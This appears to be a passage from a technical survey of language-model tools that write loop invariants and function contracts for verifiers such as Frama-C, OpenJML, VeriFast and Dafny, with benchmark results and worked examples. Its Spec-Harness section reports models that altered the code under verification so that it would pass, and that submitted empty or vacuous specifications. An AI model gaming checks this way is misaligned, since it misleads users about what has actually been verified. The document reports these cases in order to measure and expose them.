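Fan and colleagues ran the closest test of whole invariants against recombined fragments. LimICE's search solved 127 more linear problems than the same model did by writing complete invariants. Their solver checks only what it receives, whereas Automizer searches for missing statements. Removing recombination therefore hurts performance much more with a simple checker than it does with Automizer in Quokka.

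Wang and colleagues published newer results in November 2026. They used GPT-5.1 in all the tools based on language models and allowed 600 seconds per program. One of these tools, PAL2Inv, prompts the model for simple statements about every path through the loop and then combines them.

| Tool | Linear, of 316 | Nonlinear, of 50 | Several phases, of 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLOVER | 311 | 44 | 35 |
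| LaM4Inv | 311 | 31 | 25 |
| Clause2Inv | 307 | 38 | 20 |
| LORIS | 287 | 43 | 18 |
| PAL2Inv | 227 | 15 | 29 |
| Ultimate Automizer | 292 | 29 | 19 |

LaM4Inv solved none of the programs chosen by Wei's team, but here it solved 342 of the 366 linear and nonlinear programs, compared with 321 for Automizer. Automizer's score counts only programs for which it exported an invariant that passed a separate check, which is a stricter test than usual. Even so, LaM4Inv's result here makes it unlikely that its earlier failure was due to a basic weakness of recombination.

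The comparison does not include a test of GPT-5.1 answering directly in one attempt. But Wang and colleagues removed parts of CLOVER and tested it again on the 54 programs with several phases. The full system solved 35. It solved 20 with only one candidate formula per branch instead of several, and 27 when the model had to rewrite the whole invariant after each failure rather than one branch's formula.

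In one program with four phases, as x rises to 10,000, y first rises by 1 per pass, then by 4, then falls by 4 and finally by 1. GPT-5.1 placed all three boundaries between phases correctly, but its equations for the last three phases were wrong. For example, it proposed y = −3x + 25,000 where the correct equation is y = −4x + 28,000. CLOVER solved the program by correcting the equations one at a time, but failed when the model rewrote the whole invariant instead.

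In July 2026, Wu and colleagues tested InvWeaver with newer models, released that year, on 152 harder programs, many of which involve arrays, graphs or other data structures. Automizer solved only 28 of the 82 programs with several loops and 35 of the 70 with one, so it could not reliably supply whatever the model leaves out in Quokka. The sorting program described earlier has nine invariants spread over two loops. If the model supplied only one condition in one place, the verifier would have to find most of them.

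The table compares InvWeaver's guided repair with the version that returns only a list of failures.

| Model | Failure list only | Guided repair | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 96 | 112 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76 | 117 | 41 |
| GPT-5.5 | 110 | 140 | 30 |

The middle column offers some support for direct checking. GPT-5.5 averaged only 1.1 proposals across its 110 successes, so nearly all came from the first attempt. However, the prompts already included information about how the loops depend on each other, and the model had to supply invariants for every loop.

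Guided repair still added 30 programs with GPT-5.5, the model with the highest score. That gain was smaller than with DeepSeek-V4-Pro but larger than with Qwen3.7-Max, whose first answers were worse than GPT-5.5's. These results don't show that repair becomes less useful as first answers improve, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

Recent tools still use both methods. *Whiel* (2026), a platform for proofs about how programs relate to each other, uses a version of Houdini that sorts candidates into levels and adds each level's survivors to the invariants already proved. In *Learning from Mutants*, King (2026) trains small models for repair. He changes correct invariants until verification fails, then trains the model to recover the original from the damaged version and the verifier's report. Adding these examples to ordinary training data improved results over repeated attempts,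 and invariants with several changes were more useful than those with one.

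## Generating preconditions and postconditions for whole programs

Most of the tools described so far work inside one function, where the missing specifications are loop invariants. A program with several functions also needs a contract for each of them, which consists of a precondition and a postcondition. Li and Song (2026), in *Natural Language based Specification and Verification*, describe how a verifier uses contracts. When it checks a function that calls another, it does not analyse the body of the called function (the callee) again. It relies on the callee's contract instead:

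| | Inside the function | At every call |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | The verifier assumes it | The verifier must prove it |
| Postcondition | The verifier must prove it | The verifier assumes it |

The verifier proves and assumes both loop invariants and contracts, but a loop invariant applies within a single loop, while a contract links the proof of one function to the proofs of all its callers.

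### A contract that moves the error

Suppose a shop's program contains these two functions:

```
// precondition: x ≥ 0
// postcondition: result ≥ 0
int take_one(int x) { return x - 1; }

// precondition: stock ≥ 0
// postcondition: result ≥ 0
int sell(int stock) { return take_one(stock); }
```

The verifier rejects `take_one` because it returns −1 when x is 0. It accepts `sell` because stock ≥ 0 implies the precondition of `take_one`, which lets the verifier assume that the result of `take_one` is not negative. But `sell(0)` returns −1, so a proof of a caller guarantees the caller's behavior only once the verifier has also proved the functions it calls.

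Strengthening the precondition of `take_one` to x ≥ 1 makes that function provable, but the verifier then rejects `sell`, because stock can be 0 at the call. Changing only the specification has moved the reported error from `take_one` to `sell`.

There are several ways to repair this. The programmer can make `sell` test for an empty stock. The model can strengthen the precondition of `sell` to stock ≥ 1, which passes the obligation on to the callers of `sell`. The model can also restore x ≥ 0 and weaken the postcondition of `take_one` to "result = x − 1". The verifier then accepts `take_one` but can't prove that `sell` returns a non-negative number. The right choice depends on what should happen when the stock is empty, which the verifier can't determine.

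The example also shows why preconditions are harder to filter than loop invariants. The verifier assumes a function's precondition when proving that function, so it can detect that the precondition is too strong only when it checks the callers. A tool that checks each function as soon as the model has written its contract may therefore accept a precondition that callers can't satisfy.

### AutoSpec: from the callees upwards

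AutoSpec, the tool that Wen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Enchanting Program Specification Synthesis by Large Language Models using Static Analysis*, present, generates contracts and loop invariants for C programs. It works as follows:

1. It builds a graph of the functions and loops that the target property involves, with an edge from each one to those it calls or contains.
2. It starts with the parts that depend on no others and works upwards. For each part, it gives the model the code, the specifications of the parts below it and a few worked examples.
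3. Frama-C checks the answers, and AutoSpec deletes specifications that contain syntax errors or that Frama-C can't prove.
4. Frama-C tries to prove the target property. If it fails, AutoSpec goes through the graph again and asks for further specifications, up to five passes in total.

In a program that sorts an array by repeatedly swapping neighbours, AutoSpec starts with the swap function, whose postcondition is that the values at two memory locations have been exchanged. The inner loop's invariants can then rely on this postcondition. AutoSpec delays proving the inner loop's invariants until it also has the outer loop's invariants, because the inner loop uses variables that the outer loop controls.

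In one test program, a function returns the sum of three numbers in memory. The first pass produced a precondition that the three pointers are valid and a postcondition that the result is the sum. Both were correct, but the proof failed because the contract didn't specify whether the function changes the three numbers. In the second pass, the model added a frame condition, which lists the memory a function may change. Here the list was empty, and the proof succeeded.

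Further passes can strengthen a weak postcondition in this way, but they can't correct a precondition that is too strong, because the published algorithm keeps everything it has accepted.

With GPT-3.5, AutoSpec proved the target properties of 199 out of 251 programs, but 200 of the 251 needed only loop invariants. It solved 168 of those. The other 51 came from a collection of Frama-C exercises, many of which need contracts, and it solved 31. Successful runs took 89 seconds on average, mostly for checking.

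Wen and colleagues used the same 51 programs to test the parts of their method:

| Version | Programs solved |
|---|---|
| Whole program in one prompt, no examples | 5 |
| Whole program in one prompt, three examples | 9 |
| Program split into parts, three examples | 26 |
| Full method, one pass | 27 |
| Full method, five passes | 31 |

Splitting the program made by far the biggest difference. The paper does not explain exactly how the versions with 26 and 27 programs differ, so the table can't show how much deleting rejected specifications contributed.

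Wen and colleagues also ran AutoSpec five times on each of six functions from a parser for security certificates. AutoSpec solved the four functions that do not depend on the others in every run, with average times of 12 to 24 seconds. The other two call functions from the set. AutoSpec solved each of them in only two runs, with average times of about 4 and 16 minutes. These two functions are also among the longest, so the calls may not be the only reason for the worse results.

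### SpecGen: changing a failed specification

Deletion discards specifications that are nearly right. In *SpecGen*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to save them by making small changes. Their tool writes specifications for Java programs and checks them with OpenJML.

SpecGen begins with a dialogue. OpenJML reports one error at a time, and SpecGen returns it to the model, with advice that the researchers wrote for common errors. If the specifications still fail after ten rounds, SpecGen stops asking the model and generates variants of the last answer itself. It uses four kinds of change:

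- Comparisons: replace ≤ with <, for instance, or = with ≠.
- Logical connectives: exchange "and" and "or", or change the direction of an implication.
- Arithmetic: exchange + and −.
- Quantifiers: exchange "for all" and "there exists".

A change to a comparison has a weight of −1, a change to a connective −2, and a change of either other kind −4. A variant's score is the sum of its changes' weights. Whenever OpenJML refutes a specification, SpecGen replaces it with the highest-scoring remaining variant, so it tries small and likely changes first. If every variant fails, SpecGen drops the specification.

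Suppose the model proposes x − y = n for the loop that moves x into y. Houdini would delete it. SpecGen instead tries x − y ≠ n first, which scores −1 but is false on entry. It then tries x + y = n, which scores −4 and is the statement required for the proof.

SpecGen gives up Houdini's guarantee in exchange. Houdini only removes candidates from its pool, so a candidate that has failed could not pass later. SpecGen also adds statements, and a new statement may support a candidate that SpecGen has already discarded. For example, if the model's answer also contained y ≤ n, OpenJML would refute that candidate in the first round, before x + y = n had been added to support it.

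The tests covered 385 Java programs. Of these, 265 came from a verification competition, most of which had no loops. The researchers assembled the other 120, which averaged about 21 lines. All the methods based on a language model used GPT-3.5 and had ten trials per program. A verifier call is one run of OpenJML.

| Method | Programs with accepted specifications | Verifier calls per run |
|---|---|---|
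| Houdini with templates | 98 | not reported |
| One answer, four examples | 164 | not reported |
| Dialogue only | 218 | 7.07 |
| AutoSpec | 247 | 16.19 |
| SpecGen | 279 | 15.51 |

There was no target property to prove, so the middle column counts only specifications that agree with the code.

SpecGen succeeded on 61 more programs than dialogue alone, but needed about eight more verifier calls per run. Changes to comparisons mattered most, and without them the total fell from 279 programs to 223. The order of the variants mattered less, though picking them at random raised the number of calls from 15.51 to 18.44.

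Ma and colleagues also report that a single trial succeeded on average 59.97% of the time with SpecGen and 46.13% with AutoSpec. The SpecGen figure does not match their results for each group of programs, which give an average of about 49.5%, so a single run of SpecGen was probably only slightly more reliable than one of AutoSpec. SpecGen's advantage was clearest on nested loops, where it succeeded on 13 of 21 programs and AutoSpec on 8.

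Fifteen doctoral students rated specifications for 15 of the programs on a scale from 1 to 5. SpecGen's specifications averaged 4.54, and those by human experts averaged 4.83. The study covered only programs that the template-based tools could also handle, so its results are probably weak evidence about the harder ones.

### SpecSyn: contracts strong enough for the callers

If a tool works upwards from callees to callers, the model writes a function's postcondition before it processes the callers. The postcondition can then be correct but too weak for what the callers need. *SpecSyn* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for larger C programs.

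SpecSyn also divides the program and starts with the callees, but it keeps functions that call each other in one unit, so it can handle recursion. For each unit, it first prompts a model to plan in ordinary language which contracts and invariants the target properties will require. The model then writes the specifications for one function or loop at a time. Frama-C checks them, and SpecSyn keeps the proved ones and returns the errors to the model for up to five rounds.

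The next step measures how strong the accepted specifications are. SpecSyn makes altered versions of the code that should behave differently and checks the same specifications against each version. The strength is the share of versions that fail the check:

strength = rejected versions / all versions.

If fewer than 75% of the altered versions fail, SpecSyn shows the model one that passed and prompts it for a specification that would exclude that version. For example, `take_one` has the precondition x ≥ 1 and returns x − 1. An altered version that returns x still satisfies the postcondition "result ≥ 0". The model could respond with "result = x − 1", which excludes the altered version and specifies the exact return value.

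This measure can make the specifications seem stronger than they are, because SpecSyn also counts a version as rejected when Frama-C merely fails to prove a specification for it. The proof may fail only because the altered loop is harder to verify.

Ma and colleagues compared SpecSyn with several tools, including Preguss, which they describe as a concurrent approach. Preguss uses static analysis to list the places where a runtime error might occur, then prompts the model for specifications that rule these errors out. They also tested Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, which ran GPT-5 and could call Frama-C at any point. The table shows how many target properties Frama-C proved with each tool's specifications.

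| Tool | Functional behaviour, of 608 | No runtime errors, of 544 | Small competition programs, of 269 | Total, of 1,421 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecSyn | 560 | 324 | 138 | 1,022 |
| Codex | 475 | 287 | 121 | 883 |
| Preguss | 85 | 337 | 88 | 510 |
| SpecGen | 274 | 111 | 90 | 475 |
| AutoSpec | 54 | 177 | 28 | 259 |

SpecSyn's lead over Preguss comes mostly from the first column. Preguss was built to prove the absence of runtime errors, and it proved slightly more of those properties than SpecSyn did. For the first column, three doctoral students translated documentation and test suites into assertions. They kept only the assertions they had proved with Frama-C, so a score of 92% there does not measure performance on properties that nobody has proved before.

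Codex, a capable model that could run the verifier but followed no fixed procedure, did better than every specialised tool except SpecSyn and achieved 86% of SpecSyn's total. The scores of the two older tools are less informative, because SpecGen was designed for Java and AutoSpec made only about five model queries per file, although its method requires one for each function and loop.

To see which parts of SpecSyn mattered, the researchers wrote or collected reference specifications for 50 C programs and measured what share of these the generated specifications matched. The full system matched 75.9%. This fell to 70.6% without the plan, 63.3% without refinement and 60.2% without dividing the program. The version without refinement also produced more incorrect specifications, apparently because removing refinement also removed the repair rounds, so the separate effect of the strength measure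 is unclear.

These methods require a lot of checking. SpecSyn averaged 350 Frama-C runs, 148 model queries and nearly two hours per file. Preguss made 345 runs in about 85 minutes. SpecGen made 587 calls, compared with its earlier average of 15.51 on small Java programs.

### AutoACSL: facts from static analysis

A model may overlook a precondition because the danger is not obvious from the code. *AutoACSL* (Zhou, Luo and Xu, 2026) gives the example of a function that adds up an array's elements and divides the total by the array's size. Asked for a complete contract, a model required the size to be positive, which prevents division by zero. But it did not limit the elements' values, so the sum could exceed the largest integer the variable can hold.

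AutoACSL extracts such facts before it calls the model. It converts the program into a graph that combines the syntax with the order of execution and the flow of data. From this graph it collects the arithmetic that involves the inputs, the result of each path through the function, and the way each loop updates its variables. For recursive functions, it looks for an argument that shrinks with every call. It puts these facts into the prompt, with instructions for using them. The model then added the missing bound for the array function.

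Frama-C checks the model's whole answer, and AutoACSL returns any errors and unproved conditions to the model. AutoACSL stops when Frama-C has proved everything, when the results no longer improve, or when it reaches a limit. If Frama-C didn't fully prove any answer, AutoACSL keeps the one with the highest share of proved conditions.

This fallback gives up one of the main benefits of checking, because an answer with 19 of 20 conditions proved may contain a false specification, and some of the 19 proofs may assume it. Houdini's final set would be smaller but valid. A programmer can still use a partly proved answer as a draft. The share of proved conditions is only a rough guide to quality, since a model can raise it by adding statements that are easy to prove.

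The tests used 604 C programs. With Gemini 3, 98% of the specifications had no syntax errors, and Frama-C fully proved 96%. The 96% appears to be a share of the specifications without syntax errors, which would mean full proofs for about 94% of all programs. The corresponding figures for Grok 4.1 are 74% and 91%, which give 67% of all programs by the same calculation.

Adding the extracted facts to a code-only prompt increased the share of full proofs by 25% to 52%, depending on the model. With Gemini 3, programs that combine loops with pointers or several arrays remained the hardest, though their share of full proofs rose from 44% to 77%.

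Zhou and colleagues also ran AutoACSL with GPT-3.5 on AutoSpec's 51 exercises and six parser functions. It fully proved 45 of these 57, compared with 37 in AutoSpec's published results. The two counts may not measure the same thing, because AutoSpec had to prove a target fixed in advance, while AutoACSL had to prove the specification it had written.

### Contracts about memory

Programs that build lists or trees need contracts that describe how the data is laid out in memory. Separation logic adds statements such as "p points to 5", which means that location p contains 5 and the current function has permission to access it. Its separating conjunction joins statements about parts of memory that do not overlap, so changing one part can't affect what the verifier has proved about the other.

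*An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* tests how well language models write such specifications for VeriFast, a verifier based on this logic. One function that appends an element to a list has 16 lines of code but needs 34 lines of auxiliary specifications. Many of those lines are "open" and "close" statements, which tell VeriFast when to replace a term such as "list" with its definition and when to change it back.

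The researchers first compared eight prompting methods and ten models on 45 functions they wrote themselves. They then tested the best method with three models on all 303 functions in their collection. This method handles one function at a time and adds relevant passages from VeriFast's tutorial. Each model received every function in three forms and had one attempt at each, with no repair. VeriFast accepted 855 of the 2,727 answers, or 31.4%.

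The models did better when they received more of the contract. They succeeded in 24.6% of cases when the prompt described the intended behaviour in ordinary language, 29.5% when it gave a formal precondition and postcondition, and 39.9% when these also included the extra details VeriFast needs. The kind of function mattered even more, with a success rate of 51.2% for the simplest group and 11.4% for functions with loops.

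For a closer look at the failures, the researchers chose 50 functions that the models often got wrong. They repaired the failed answers by hand and sorted the errors into three kinds:

| Kind of error | Number | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Compile | 383 (23%) | VeriFast could not read the specification |
| Practical | 1,167 (71%) | The logic was right, but VeriFast needed another step |
| Theoretical | 102 (6%) | The specification was false or too weak |

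In a typical practical error, the model left out an "open" statement in a function that merges two heaps, which are tree-shaped data structures. If both heaps are empty, the definition of a heap fixes their minimum values, but VeriFast uses this fact only after an "open" statement. In a theoretical error, a loop set ten array elements to zero, but the invariant stated only that ten elements existed.

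Filtering could repair only some of these failures. Among the 767 errors in "open", "close" and similar statements, 58% were omissions and 31% were superfluous statements, and deletion helps only with the superfluous ones. VeriFast can also insert some of these statements itself, and the researchers found that this option would have fixed 39.4% of the "open" and "close" errors. All three models date from 2024 or 2025, so the success rates are better evidence of the task's difficulty than of what current models can do.

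### When a proof depends on many contracts

Results for single functions are a poor guide to results for whole programs. Li and Song cite a benchmark on which models verified 3.69% of tasks with several functions, compared with more than 58% on earlier benchmarks with single functions. A drop this large could occur even if the models reasoned equally well about each function, because six functions that each have an independent 58% chance of success all succeed only 3.8% of the time.

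Contracts in real programs depend on each other, because a mistake in one function's contract can break the proofs of all its callers. If a precondition is strengthened, every caller has more to prove at the call, and if a postcondition is weakened, callers can no longer assume everything they did before. After either change, the verifier has to check the function and its direct callers again. It has to check functions further up the call graph only if the callers' contracts change too.

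It is also harder to tell which specification is wrong. When a single loop fails the preservation check, the fault is usually in that loop's invariants. When the verifier can't prove a precondition at a call, the precondition may be too strong, the caller's own precondition may be too weak, an earlier call's postcondition may omit a necessary fact, or the code may contain a bug.

InvWeaver traces a failure backwards to decide which loop to revise. The published algorithms of AutoSpec and SpecSyn have no such step for functions. Suppose the model gives `take_one` the precondition x ≥ 10, which is stronger than necessary. The proof of `take_one` succeeds, so both tools would keep the contract, and the proof of `sell` then fails for a stock of 5. The model can add stock ≥ 10 to the precondition of `sell`, but this moves the failure to the callers of `sell`, where the model can do the same again.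 The proof finally fails in a function where the stock is actually 5, possibly several calls away from the contract that caused the failure.

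## What a passed check does not show

When a model writes both the specification and the proof, the verifier can accept a specification that requires almost nothing of the program. This is less of a problem for loop invariants, because the property to be proved is fixed in advance.

### Why a fixed target matters

For the loop that moves x into y, the invariant "true" is inductive, but it does not imply the target y = n, so the proof fails. If the model writes the contract itself, it can give the same program the postcondition "true" (`ensures true` in the Java Modeling Language, JML), and the verifier will accept it. The verifier would also accept this contract if each pass added 2 to y instead of 1.

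If a tool deletes failed specifications and has no target to prove, it can always succeed by deleting nearly everything, including every statement about the program's result. An empty set of specifications passes any check except the verifier's built-in tests for runtime errors. Loopy does have a target, so it treats an empty set as a failure.

A contradictory precondition makes any postcondition provable. Suppose `take_one`, which returns x − 1, has the precondition "x > 0 and x < 0" and the postcondition "result = 1000". The verifier accepts this contract because no input satisfies the precondition, so no input can refute the postcondition. Logicians call such a proof vacuous. The entry check removes contradictory loop invariants, but only a call to the function can expose a contradictory precondition, and a benchmark of single functions usually has no calls.

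Most weak contracts are harder to spot than the word "true", which a tool can easily search for. *Re:Form* (2025) classifies 115 failures of a small model that writes programs and specifications in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. In 60 cases the specification was too weak, in 51 the verifier could not prove it, and only 4 specifications were trivial.

### How much the accepted specifications contain

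In *Spec-Harness* (2026), Misu, Lopes and colleagues retested SpecGen and AutoSpec, the two contract generators described earlier, on the 120 Java methods in SpecGenBench and 662 from FormalBench, a benchmark with its own prompts that Le-Cong, Le and Murray introduced in *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (2025). Misu and colleagues combined 11 prompting methods with six models and added two tools that use no language model, Daikon and a version of Houdini with template candidates. Across the two sets, this gave 136 runs, in which OpenJML accepted 14,936 specifications.

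| Method | SpecGenBench, best run | FormalBench, best run | Accepted, all runs | No postcondition | Code changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houdini | 94.2% | 66.9% | 556 | 16.7% | 0% |
| Daikon | 28.3% | 24.0% | 193 | 21.2% | 0% |
| SpecGen | 68.3% | 37.2% | 4,552 | 33.5% | 11.3% |
| AutoSpec | 59.2% | 30.2% | 4,476 | 35.7% | 0.1% |
| FormalBench prompts | 64.2% | 37.6% | 5,159 | 2.6% | 6.2% |

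Of the accepted specifications, 3,395 (22.7%) had no postcondition, and 1,888 of these were the original method with no annotations at all. In one run, AutoSpec's prompt without examples appeared to succeed on 38.5% of FormalBench, but all 255 accepted answers were unannotated methods. That run used a Java version of AutoSpec that SpecGen's developers wrote. In its original C tests, AutoSpec had to prove a fixed target, so an empty answer would usually have failed.

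Another 840 accepted specifications (5.6%) came with altered code. In 657 of them, the model had changed the method body, so OpenJML had verified a different program.

### Why Houdini's score is misleading

Houdini scores 94.2% on SpecGenBench, far above the 68.3% of the best method based on a language model. But Houdini deletes only what the verifier fails to prove, and the verifier assumes preconditions instead of proving them. With no callers to violate them, all the guessed preconditions stay, including those that contradict each other. In 90.7% of Houdini's accepted specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition ruled out every valid input, so the proof was vacuous.

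This happens because Houdini was run on isolated methods, whereas Flanagan and Leino designed it for whole programs. In SpecGen's original tests, Houdini produced accepted specifications for only 98 of 385 programs, a set that included the 120 in SpecGenBench. It now succeeds on 113 of those 120, more than its original total, so the two versions of Houdini must differ, possibly in which preconditions they guess.

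### Four measures of a contract

To measure what an accepted contract contains, Misu and colleagues compare it with concrete inputs and outputs. Their example is a method called `changeCase`, which turns a lowercase letter into a capital and a capital into a lowercase letter, and returns any other character unchanged. A model wrote this contract for it, and OpenJML accepted it:

```
// precondition: 'A' ≤ c ≤ 'z'
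// postcondition: if 'a' ≤ c ≤ 'z', then 'A' ≤ result ≤ 'Z'
char changeCase(char c)
```

The comparisons use the characters' numeric codes. The precondition is too strong, since it excludes characters such as "+" and "~", which the method handles correctly. The postcondition is too weak, because it allows any capital letter as the result for "b" and any character as the result for "B".

Spec-Harness calculates four scores:

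- Postcondition correctness is the share of correct input-output pairs that the contract accepts.
- Postcondition completeness is the share of altered, wrong outputs that it rejects.
- Precondition correctness is the share of valid inputs that the precondition admits.
- Precondition completeness is the share of invalid inputs, on which the method fails, that the precondition rejects.

Suppose the tests for `changeCase` consist of three inputs and four altered outputs:

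| Input | Correct output | Altered output | Input admitted? | Correct output accepted? | Altered output rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | B | C | yes | yes | no |
| b | B | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| B | b | c | yes | yes | no |
| + | + | 7 | no | yes | no |

The contract accepts the correct output for all three inputs, so its postcondition correctness is 100%. It would accept any output for "+", including the altered output "7", because the precondition excludes this character and the postcondition restricts the result only for lowercase letters. Postcondition completeness is therefore one in four, and precondition correctness is two in three. The low scores show that the postcondition needs strengthening and the precondition needs weakening. Precondition completeness is undefined because `changeCase` never fails. For a method that divides by the length of an array, this score would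 depend on whether the precondition excludes an empty array.

The four scores also expose empty and vacuous contracts. The postcondition "true" has perfect correctness and zero completeness. A contradictory precondition has zero precondition correctness but perfect precondition completeness, since it rejects every invalid input.

Spec-Harness calculates the scores without running the method. It replaces the body with fixed values for the input and output, then has OpenJML try to prove that the contract accepts them and, separately, that it rejects them. If neither proof succeeds within the time limit, the case does not count, so a solver timeout cannot make a weak contract look strong.

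### How many contracts pass, and whether feedback helps

Misu and colleagues scored nearly all the accepted specifications on five input-output pairs per method. They set the score to zero if the specification had no postcondition or the model had changed the code. Postcondition correctness, which measures how well a specification holds on valid executions, was at least 75% for 65.2% of the specifications. Postcondition completeness, which measures how well it rejects wrong outputs, was at least 75% for 40.1%. Only 35.6% scored at least 75% on both.

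On this combined test, SpecGen's best run fell from 68% to 44% on SpecGenBench and from 37% to 11% on FormalBench. Houdini fell from 94% to 2% on SpecGenBench and from 67% to 0% on FormalBench. Daikon also did badly, because its postconditions mostly repeated values from the runs it had observed. For a method that returns the absolute value of a number, a typical postcondition listed three observed inputs and three possible results.

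The 35.6% is a rough estimate. Two doctoral students judged 100 accepted specifications without seeing the scores, and the combined test matched their final verdict on 67. Most disagreements involved preconditions that exclude valid inputs, which the combined test does not measure directly. Other errors make scores too low. For example, the fixed-value checks cannot represent a method that changes an array in place.

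These scores can also guide a model. OpenJML's verdict alone was of limited use. When an optimiser rewrote prompts to raise OpenJML's acceptance rate on SpecGenBench, a plain prompt improved from 39.8% to 46.6%, only matching the best hand-written prompt. The researchers then tested three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and their own VeriAct, with and without access to the four scores. Each agent had ten tool calls per method. The table shows the results on 120 methods from each benchmark, measured on tests the agents had not seen. "Passed both" means at least 75% on both postcondition scores.

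| Agent | SpecGenBench, passed both | SpecGenBench, verified | FormalBench, passed both | FormalBench, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52% → 62% | 86% → 74% | 23% → 28% | 68% → 45% |
| Codex | 60% → 75% | 88% → 88% | 25% → 41% | 74% → 69% |
| VeriAct | 57% → 63% | 90% → 88% | 25% → 28% | 87% → 68% |

With feedback, all three agents wrote more contracts that passed both tests, although the gain was statistically significant only for Codex on both benchmarks and Claude Code on SpecGenBench. OpenJML usually accepted fewer of their contracts, because stronger postconditions are harder to prove. In 37 cases, Claude Code submitted a contract that reached the required scores but failed verification. The study did not test whether filtering could have kept the provable parts of those contracts. Feedback also made each task take 1.4 to 2.2 times as long.

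### Changing the program to test the contract

FormalBench measures a specification's completeness much as SpecSyn measures strength, by the share of altered programs (mutants) that fail verification. This also exposes vacuous contracts, because a contradictory precondition lets every mutant pass. Le-Cong and colleagues found that specifications people had judged complete averaged 91% on this measure, compared with 77% for incomplete ones.

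FormalBench calculates its completeness score only for specifications that OpenJML has accepted for the original code. CodeLlama-34B scored 100%, but OpenJML had accepted only 0.1% of its specifications, or about one program out of 700. The score therefore means little without the acceptance rate.

A single score is also little help in repairing a contract. For `changeCase`, Misu and colleagues generated 33 mutants. The model's contract scored 36%, the postcondition "true" scored 9%, and an exact postcondition scored 94%. Removing the faulty precondition from the model's contract raised its score only to 39%. The exact postcondition couldn't reach 100% because two mutants behave the same as the original. The postcondition "true" scored above zero because OpenJML failed to prove a safety check in some of the mutated code, which FormalBench counts as detecting the fault.

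In a larger sample, only 27% of the detections came from a postcondition that rejected the mutant. Another 32% were timeouts, and the rest were other verification failures. Even so, FormalBench's score agreed better with human ratings of completeness than Spec-Harness's did on the 55 specifications scored by both. FormalBench's score is useful for ranking contracts, but Spec-Harness's four scores are more useful for correcting them.

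Equivalent mutants also take people time to identify. In *MutDafny*, Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025) applied the same idea to 794 Dafny programs, whose specifications detected 82% of the mutants on average. They then spent eight hours inspecting 284 undetected mutants from 24 files. Of these, 157 were equivalent to the original program, 77 pointed to five weak specifications, and 50 were inconclusive. Specifications with a high average score can therefore still have serious gaps, such as a contract for tree insertion that does not require the new value to be in the tree.

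*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) replaced the score with evidence that anyone can recheck. Its tool shows that a specification is weak by finding a second implementation that Dafny also accepts and a valid input on which the two programs return different results. It shows that a specification is strong by calling the method twice with the same input and having Dafny prove, from the contract alone, that the results must be equal.

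One method in the benchmark calculates how many rungs must be added to a ladder. Its specification was labeled "strong", but the postcondition requires only that the result is not negative, so replacing the whole body with "return 0" still passes verification. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462 and the replacement returns 0.

The researchers certified 3,323 of the 3,910 verified methods' specifications as weak and the other 587 as strong. In one benchmark's single-method files, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong were weak. "Weak" means only that the specification allows more than one result, which may be intentional. For example, if a method may return shared elements in any order, its specification should allow both [4, 5] and [5, 4]. A strong specification can also be wrong, because the single result it allows may not be the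 intended one.

### Testing postconditions written from a description

The contract can also come from a description in ordinary language, which makes it depend less on the code. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) had models write postconditions for 164 Python exercises. They counted a postcondition as correct if it held for the reference solution on every test input. They measured its completeness as the share of faulty programs it rejected on at least one of those inputs. A language model wrote the faulty programs, because its mistakes may resemble real bugs more closely than errors made by changing one operator at a time.

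GPT-4 was right 63% of the time when asked for a full postcondition from the description alone, and its correct answers rejected 85% of the faulty programs on average. When asked for a simple postcondition, it was right 77% of the time, but its correct answers rejected only 52%. An acceptance rate by itself therefore favours less demanding postconditions. Statements about the type of the result, such as that it is an integer, rejected only 27%. The postconditions could still be useful in practice. In a separate test on large Java projects, they caught 64 historical bugs.

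The correctness score depends on the quality of the tests. With the benchmark's original, much smaller test suite, about 7% of GPT-4's apparent successes were false when it was given ten attempts. The method also has to execute the postcondition, which is often impossible when the postcondition makes a claim about all possible values.

Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, had Dafny check the postcondition against fixed inputs and outputs, which required neither execution nor an implementation. One task is to find the shared elements of two arrays. For [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], a correct result is [4, 5]. The model's postcondition required every element of the result to be in both arrays, with no repetitions. It did not require every shared element to be present, so it accepted the incomplete results [4] and [5] as well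 as [4, 5]. The postcondition's completeness score was 60%, although human reviewers had labelled it strong.

Spec-Harness uses the same approach and extends it to preconditions. It also requires a proof that the contract rejects a wrong output, whereas Lahiri counted a failed proof as a rejection. He argued that this is usually safe if the verifier has just proved the same contract for the correct output, but some correct statements are hard to prove even for fixed values. For example, to show that 97 is prime, the solver has to check every smaller number that might divide it. His prototype handled 64 of the 153 specifications in the dataset.

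Lahiri's check also found errors in the tests. In one test, someone had copied the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125, so a correct specification failed.

### Where the expected answers come from

If a tool gets the expected outputs by running the code, the code's bugs count as correct behaviour in the tests. Suppose `changeCase` wrongly returned a space for every digit. Tests built from its output would expect the space, and a contract that required this error could get perfect scores. Spec-Harness builds its tests from a reference implementation in this way. Its scores measure how fully a contract describes that implementation, and they measure adequacy only if the implementation does what people wanted.

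A model that reads the code to write tests can make the same mistake. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, added bugs to 145 past changes in three Python projects and kept only the bugs that the projects' own tests missed. A model then wrote tests after seeing the faulty version but not the correct one. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of its tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code, while only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the bug. Test generators usually discard or rewrite tests that fail on the current code, so they can remove tests that would have exposed a bug.

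The expected answers therefore need a source outside the program. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) argues that only the user can ultimately decide whether a specification is correct. For example, "remove duplicates" could turn [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] into [1, 2, 3, 4] or [1, 3, 4], and a strong, verified contract is possible for either meaning. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a tool that looks for inputs on which the model's candidate programs disagree and asks the user which result is right. In a study with 15 developers, the share of correct judgements about generated code rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder.

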